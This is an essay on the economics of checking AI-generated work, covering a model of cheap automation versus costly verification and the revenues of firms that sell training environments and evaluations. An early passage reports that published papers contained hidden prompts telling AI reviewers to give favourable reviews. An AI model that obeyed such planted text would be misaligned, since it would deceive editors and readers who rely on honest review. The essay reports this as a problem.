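Submissions to the high-energy theory section of the preprint server arXiv rose by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. If readers spend the same total time on the section, each paper gets about 23% less on average. Journal reviewers can ask AI for help, but some authors have tried to exploit this. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on published papers that contain prompts meant for AI reviewers. A reviewer who gives such a paper to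 a model without reading it may get the verdict the author asked for.

The supply of human checkers could also shrink. Physicists traditionally develop their judgment by doing long calculations as students, and AI can now do many of those calculations for a few dollars. Huxiu reports that Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now. This is only one physicist's decision, but if many others do the same, in ten years fewer people will be able to tell whether a theorem such as the one on Yang–Mills theory matches what its authors announced.

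## Who earns the money when output is cheap

Good checking could stay scarce without making anybody rich. The argument's last premise, that the scarce input earns the money, relies on the economics of complements, which are things people use together. If printers get cheaper, more people buy them, and demand for ink rises. Likewise, if AI makes reports cheap to write and clients only want checked reports, demand for checking rises.

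Even when demand rises, checking pays well only if few people can do it. Suppose a client will pay up to $1,000 for a checked report, which costs $800 to write and $100 to check. AI then cuts the cost of writing to $20. If only one person can do the check, that person can charge almost $980. If many people can do the same necessary check and will work for $100, competition pushes the price of the report down to about $120, and the client keeps the saving.

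A check that anyone can copy for free earns even less. The formal proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 depend on Lean, which is free to download. An answer key or a test suite also costs almost nothing to copy once written. A seller can charge for writing a new check or for access to a secret one, but not much for running a check that everybody already has.

### A model of cheap work and expensive checks

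Catalini and colleagues built the premise into a model of the whole economy, in which labour has two parts. Measurable capacity is work whose results people can reduce to numbers, and both people and AI agents supply it. Non-measurable capacity is the steering and checking that no metric covers, and only people supply it. The two combine as

effective labour = (non-measurable capacity)^(1 − α) × (measurable capacity)^α

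where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one half. With 100 units of each capacity, effective labour is 100. If AI raises measurable capacity to 400 units, effective labour doubles to 200. In a competitive market, each kind of capacity would receive half of the total at this value of α. The pay for a unit of non-measurable capacity therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, while the pay for a unit of measurable capacity falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

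The checkers in this example earn twice as much because the economy is twice as large. Their share of all income stays at one half, however cheap the other work becomes. Among workers, income shifts towards the checkers, because AI takes over most of the measurable work and the AI's owners collect the pay for it. But the checkers' share of all income would rise only under a different formula, in which the two capacities are harder to substitute for each other. Catalini and colleagues say they chose their formula because it is simple to work with.

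They then compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth shows / expert's experience

Accumulated knowledge includes public knowledge and companies' private data. The delay before the result is known is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. This delay counts as a cost even if the expert does little in the meantime, because the expert is still responsible for the result. Experience lowers the cost, since a practised expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting, but experienced people also earn more. If an expert with four times as much experience earns eight times as much, the check costs twice as much.

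A company automates a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on the check. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks. Eight are cheap enough to automate, five are affordable to check, and four are both.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
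| Cheap to automate | 4 | 4 |
| Expensive to automate | 1 | 1 |

The verifiable share, 0.4, is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. The measurability gap is the share that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The gap understates the danger here. Four of the ten tasks, or 0.4 of the total, are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the one task that people can check but AI can't do cheaply, and that task doesn't make the other four safer. If five tasks were cheap to automate and only the other five were affordable to check, the gap would be zero, but nobody could afford to check any of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the gap only as a rough gauge.

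More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate. Eventually all ten tasks are cheap to automate, and if people can still afford to check only five, the gap grows to 0.5 and half of AI's work goes unchecked.

### Guarantees, records and apprentices

Catalini and colleagues expect that once AI makes work cheap, companies will compete by guaranteeing the results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Suppose an AI drafts contracts for almost nothing, and 2% of them contain an error that costs the client $10,000. The average loss is $200 per contract, so an insurer that can't tell good contracts from bad ones must charge at least $200. Another company has a $30 check that catches nine in ten errors, which it can then fix at little cost. Its average loss would be $20, so each guarantee would cost it about $50. It could charge $150 and keep about $100.

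The profit lasts only while the company has a better check than its rivals. If another insurer develops an equally good one, competition will push the price towards $50. Catalini and colleagues think a few large firms could avoid this, because an insurer also needs enough money to cover big losses. They also expect the best experts to gather in those firms. Such firms might be very profitable for their owners without paying the experts much more.

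Demand for checks and guarantees also depends on the law. If clients can't make anybody pay for a bad contract, the company that drafts it has little reason to buy either. In the model, a company's verification budget rises with the share of the damage it has to pay for, and falls towards the minimum as that share nears zero. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to impose strict liability or compulsory insurance, which would create much of the demand for checking.

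They also expect high returns from "verification-grade ground truth", their term for reliable records of what happened, such as audited logs, reports of failures and the outcomes of past decisions. An insurer with records of 100,000 contracts knows which clauses led to disputes, which a new competitor would not know. Such records seem more likely to bring lasting profit than checking itself, because they take years to collect and a company can keep them private.

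The third prediction concerns junior workers, who learn to check by doing routine work. In the simplest version of the model,

change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the rate at which experience fades. Experience levels off when the gains equal the losses, at (routine work + simulated practice) / d. If routine work is 0.5, practice is zero and d is 0.1, it levels off at 5. If AI cuts routine work to 0.2, it levels off at 2, and at the same wage every check costs two and a half times as much. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. That fits the prediction, but it measures jobs and not the ability to check.

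A shortage of experts should raise the pay of those who remain, but Catalini and colleagues doubt that the higher pay will last. When an expert corrects an AI's work, the correction can become training data, which makes the expert's job easier to automate. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because somebody with similar knowledge will usually accept the paid work instead.

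### How much the model assumes

Verification is scarce in the model partly by definition. Once a machine can run a check, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, which is part of measurable capacity, rather than verification. Suppose people spend 100 hours a week on checks and AI takes over 95 of those hours. The other five still require people, so verification as the model defines it is as scarce as before, even though the need for human checkers has fallen by 95%.

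Pay depends on how much checking is left for people to do. The formula for effective labour doesn't show this because it holds α fixed, which guarantees the non-measurable side a constant share of income. If AI takes over more of the checking, it would make more sense for α to rise and that share to shrink.

The other important assumption is that AI can't reliably do the remaining checks. Catalini and colleagues do allow companies to use AI as a checker, at a cost that falls as computing power grows:

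cost of an AI check = computation needed / computing power

With enough computing power, every AI check would fit within the verification budget, and the measurability gap would appear to close. The paper argues that the gap would remain, because an AI checker tends to miss the errors that an AI producer makes. Its model represents this by multiplying the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people want by a penalty κ, which is 1 when people do the checking and much larger than 1 when AI does it.

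In the model, the pressure towards drift is proportional to κ times the gap. If AI checking reduces the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 and people spend as much time on oversight as before, the pressure rises only if κ is above 3. Catalini and colleagues assume a large κ without estimating it, so their prediction that AI checking increases the pressure comes mostly from that assumption.

Earlier experiments suggest that κ differs between tasks. The finding that nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes supports a high κ where judges rely on their own opinion. But Lean and other exact checks don't share a language model's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues also accept that AI tools could help people check faster and that simulations could train new experts. With enough investment of this kind, they think checking could keep up. Their forecast of a widening gap therefore applies if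 AI does little to make trustworthy checking cheaper, but AI has already done a lot of this in mathematics.

The cost to verify is also a crude measure for slow outcomes, because multiplying the delay by an expert's wage probably exaggerates the cost of waiting. A venture capitalist may wait seven years to see how an investment turns out, but can be responsible for 20 investments at once.

### The companies that sell checks

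Several young companies sell AI developers training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent practises a task, together with a way to score the result. If Wei is right that AI can learn whatever is easy to check, a developer who buys a good environment can probably train an AI to do the task.

*Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes one company's copies of real firms, with large codebases, support tickets, emails and chat threads. Another company, Deeptune, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor, which hires experts to help train and evaluate AI models, bought Deeptune in July 2026. According to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the agents work. Brendan Foody, Mercor's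 chief executive, wrote that a model can now learn almost any task that somebody can clearly define and score, and that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves".

A business of this kind can be very small. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work. Halluminate says it is profitable and that four of the five leading American developers of closed models are paying customers. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) is in the middle of the eight-figure range. If that means $50 million, its revenue is more than $5 million per employee. In a benchmark it published in August, seven leading models had to examine the documents for a simulated company acquisition, and the best averaged 51%.

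But Halluminate has to keep replacing its product. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that the complexity of its environments must double every six to eight months for them to remain useful for training. That would make them 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. A check loses its training value once models pass it every time, so the company's lasting product is its ability to write harder ones. Nine people built this business in about two years, which suggests that others could enter the market.

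Demand for training data has grown quickly. Snorkel AI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026). *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers its latest funding round, in September. The company sells finished datasets and environments instead of charging for experts' hours, and its chief executive, Alex Ratner, says this lets it pay experts more and still earn a healthy margin. He expects all the data developers use to need automation, but he also expects people to contribute to all of it for the foreseeable future.

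### What is left after paying the experts

Mercor offers the best evidence on who keeps the money, because figures from one of its financial documents have become public. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. It also reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts, which would be about $410 million for those six months. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

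So most of the money currently goes to the people who write and apply the checks, which supports the premise. But *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) puts Mercor's network at more than 5 million experts. If Mercor divided $410 million equally among them, each would receive about $80 for six months. Most of them must therefore be doing little or no paid work for Mercor. With so many people to choose from, the company doesn't have to pay much more than they could earn elsewhere, except for rare skills.

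Mercor expects growth and a different mix of customers to raise its gross margin to 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. Automation may also contribute. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If models take over part of the experts' work, Mercor's owners could earn more from checking while the experts earn less, as the Codifier's Curse would predict.

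Investors value companies that sell AI output at a much higher multiple of their revenue. Cognition, which makes the AI software-writing agent Devin, was valued at $48 billion in September, according to *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

| Company | Main product | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Training data and environments | Over $350 million | $3.5 billion | About 10 |
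| Mercor | Experts' training data and evaluation | Over $2 billion | $20 billion | About 10 |
| Cognition | Coding agent | Almost $900 million | $48 billion | About 53 |

Mercor's revenue figure is from June and its valuation is from November, so its true ratio of valuation to revenue is probably below 10. A high ratio means investors expect fast growth or high margins, and they could be wrong. But if they believed profits were about to move from producing software to checking it, we would expect the ratios to be closer together.

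The largest producers earn far more. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, about 50 times Mercor's. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the chipmaker. Nvidia kept 56% of its revenue after all its costs, while Mercor kept 33% before paying for its offices, research and permanent staff.

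Nvidia's profits are consistent with both Catalini and colleagues' model and Restrepo's. Catalini and colleagues expect the money to go to everything that cheap AI work requires, including hardware as well as checks. In Restrepo's model, income shifts from labour to computing power. Since a chipmaker can profit under either model, the useful comparison is between companies that sell output and companies that sell checks, and so far those selling output earn far more.

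### Whether AI developers will do their own checking

Mercor depends on very few buyers. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large AI models. A security breach in March led Meta to suspend its work with Mercor, only months before Mercor sought a $20 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). When a handful of customers provide nearly all the revenue, they can bargain hard over prices or do the work themselves.

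Some developers already build their own checks or buy into companies that sell them. DeepSeek and Nvidia trained their own verifiers for mathematical proofs, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of Mercor's largest competitors. As 張 notes, that deal also led Scale AI's other customers to look for new suppliers, since few companies want to buy training material from a firm that a rival partly owns. A developer that buys into a seller of checks can therefore create business for independent sellers.

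Independent sellers also have a cost advantage. Suppose an environment costs $1 million to build, and four developers each need one. A specialist could sell the same environment to all four for $400,000 each and make a profit of $600,000, while each developer would save $600,000. This works only while the developers are willing to train on the same material. A developer that wants an advantage over the others would have to pay for exclusive use or build its own.

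In formal mathematics, specialist companies such as Axiom Math and Math, Inc. compete directly with AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which also use AI to write formal proofs. Lean is free, and AI developers are making the proofs cheap as well. That leaves specialists to sell mostly the statement of what to prove. For commercial software, writing that statement can take years of expert work, so selling it is probably a better business than selling proofs.

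Mercor plans to find other customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to sell to more companies in Asia, including Chinese AI developers. It is also approaching ordinary businesses. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that companies will start from openly available models, train them on their own work and need a way to tell whether the models perform well. Mercor builds each business customer a private benchmark based on the customer's own standards. Foody has an obvious interest in this forecast, but the product meets two conditions for good profits, because the benchmark is hard to copy and the customer can't easily buy it elsewhere.

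### Paying for checks or for checked results

Catalini and colleagues predict that people will pay to know whether a finished piece of AI work is safe to use. Most of Mercor's sales are instead to AI developers, who mainly buy checks to train their models. At most 9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $55 million, came from other customers, and that includes younger AI companies and some training. The growth of the market for environments is good evidence that checks are valuable for producing AI, but only weak evidence that checking AI's output is profitable.

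A customer who buys access to a trained model also pays indirectly for the checks used to train it and the checks it makes while it works. We can't tell how much of a ChatGPT or Claude subscription pays for producing an answer and how much for making it right. So although companies selling the two together collect far more than companies selling checks alone, the $100 billion doesn't show that production is worth 50 times as much as checking.

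Developers' spending on outside checks gives a rough lower limit on their total spending on checking. 張 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on training data from people. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would spend about 2% of their combined annualised revenue. The estimate excludes their own staff and the computing power they use to run tests and model judges, which may cost much more.

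Buyers may prefer to buy results that have already been checked. A business that needs working software would usually rather pay one company for software that works than pay a second company to find out whether it does. In accounting, however, investors insist on an independent audit because a company has a reason to make its accounts look good. If regulators, courts or insurers demand the same independence for AI work, separate checking companies will have a secure market. Otherwise, most of the money for checking will probably go to whoever sells the finished result.

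### Figures that would decide the question

Gross margin is the simplest measure to follow. If Mercor's rises from 33% to its forecast of 56% while new competitors enter, checking is hard to copy, and the premise looks sound for the companies that sell it. If the margin stays near 33% or falls, checking is valuable but competitive, like the $100 check of the report.

Mercor forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more from ordinary companies and AI start-ups than from the large model developers, and that the developers' share of its revenue will be below a third by 2030. Reaching those targets would show that demand extends well beyond training. But some start-ups will also buy checks for training, so Mercor would have to report evaluation sales separately to show how much customers pay to check finished work.

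A better measure would be how much companies spend checking AI's work for every dollar they spend producing it. If the premise is right, this ratio should rise as production gets cheaper. But the ratio would also rise if production got cheaper and spending on checks stayed the same, so a rise supports the premise only if it comes from companies spending more on checking.

The useful figures for insurance are the premiums insurers collect for guaranteeing AI's work and the claims they pay. High premiums with low claims would mean that insurers can tell good work from bad and that competitors can't yet match them. If insurers refuse to cover the work, or charge about as much as the average loss, the profits that Catalini and colleagues expect from guarantees don't yet exist.

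None of these figures shows whether the checkers are paid well. To find out, researchers would need to compare, over several years, the hourly pay of experienced people who review AI's work with that of equally experienced people in the same field who don't. If reviewers' pay rose briefly and then fell, that would fit the Codifier's Curse. If it stayed level while the margins of the companies that hire them rose, the money from checking would be going to the owners.
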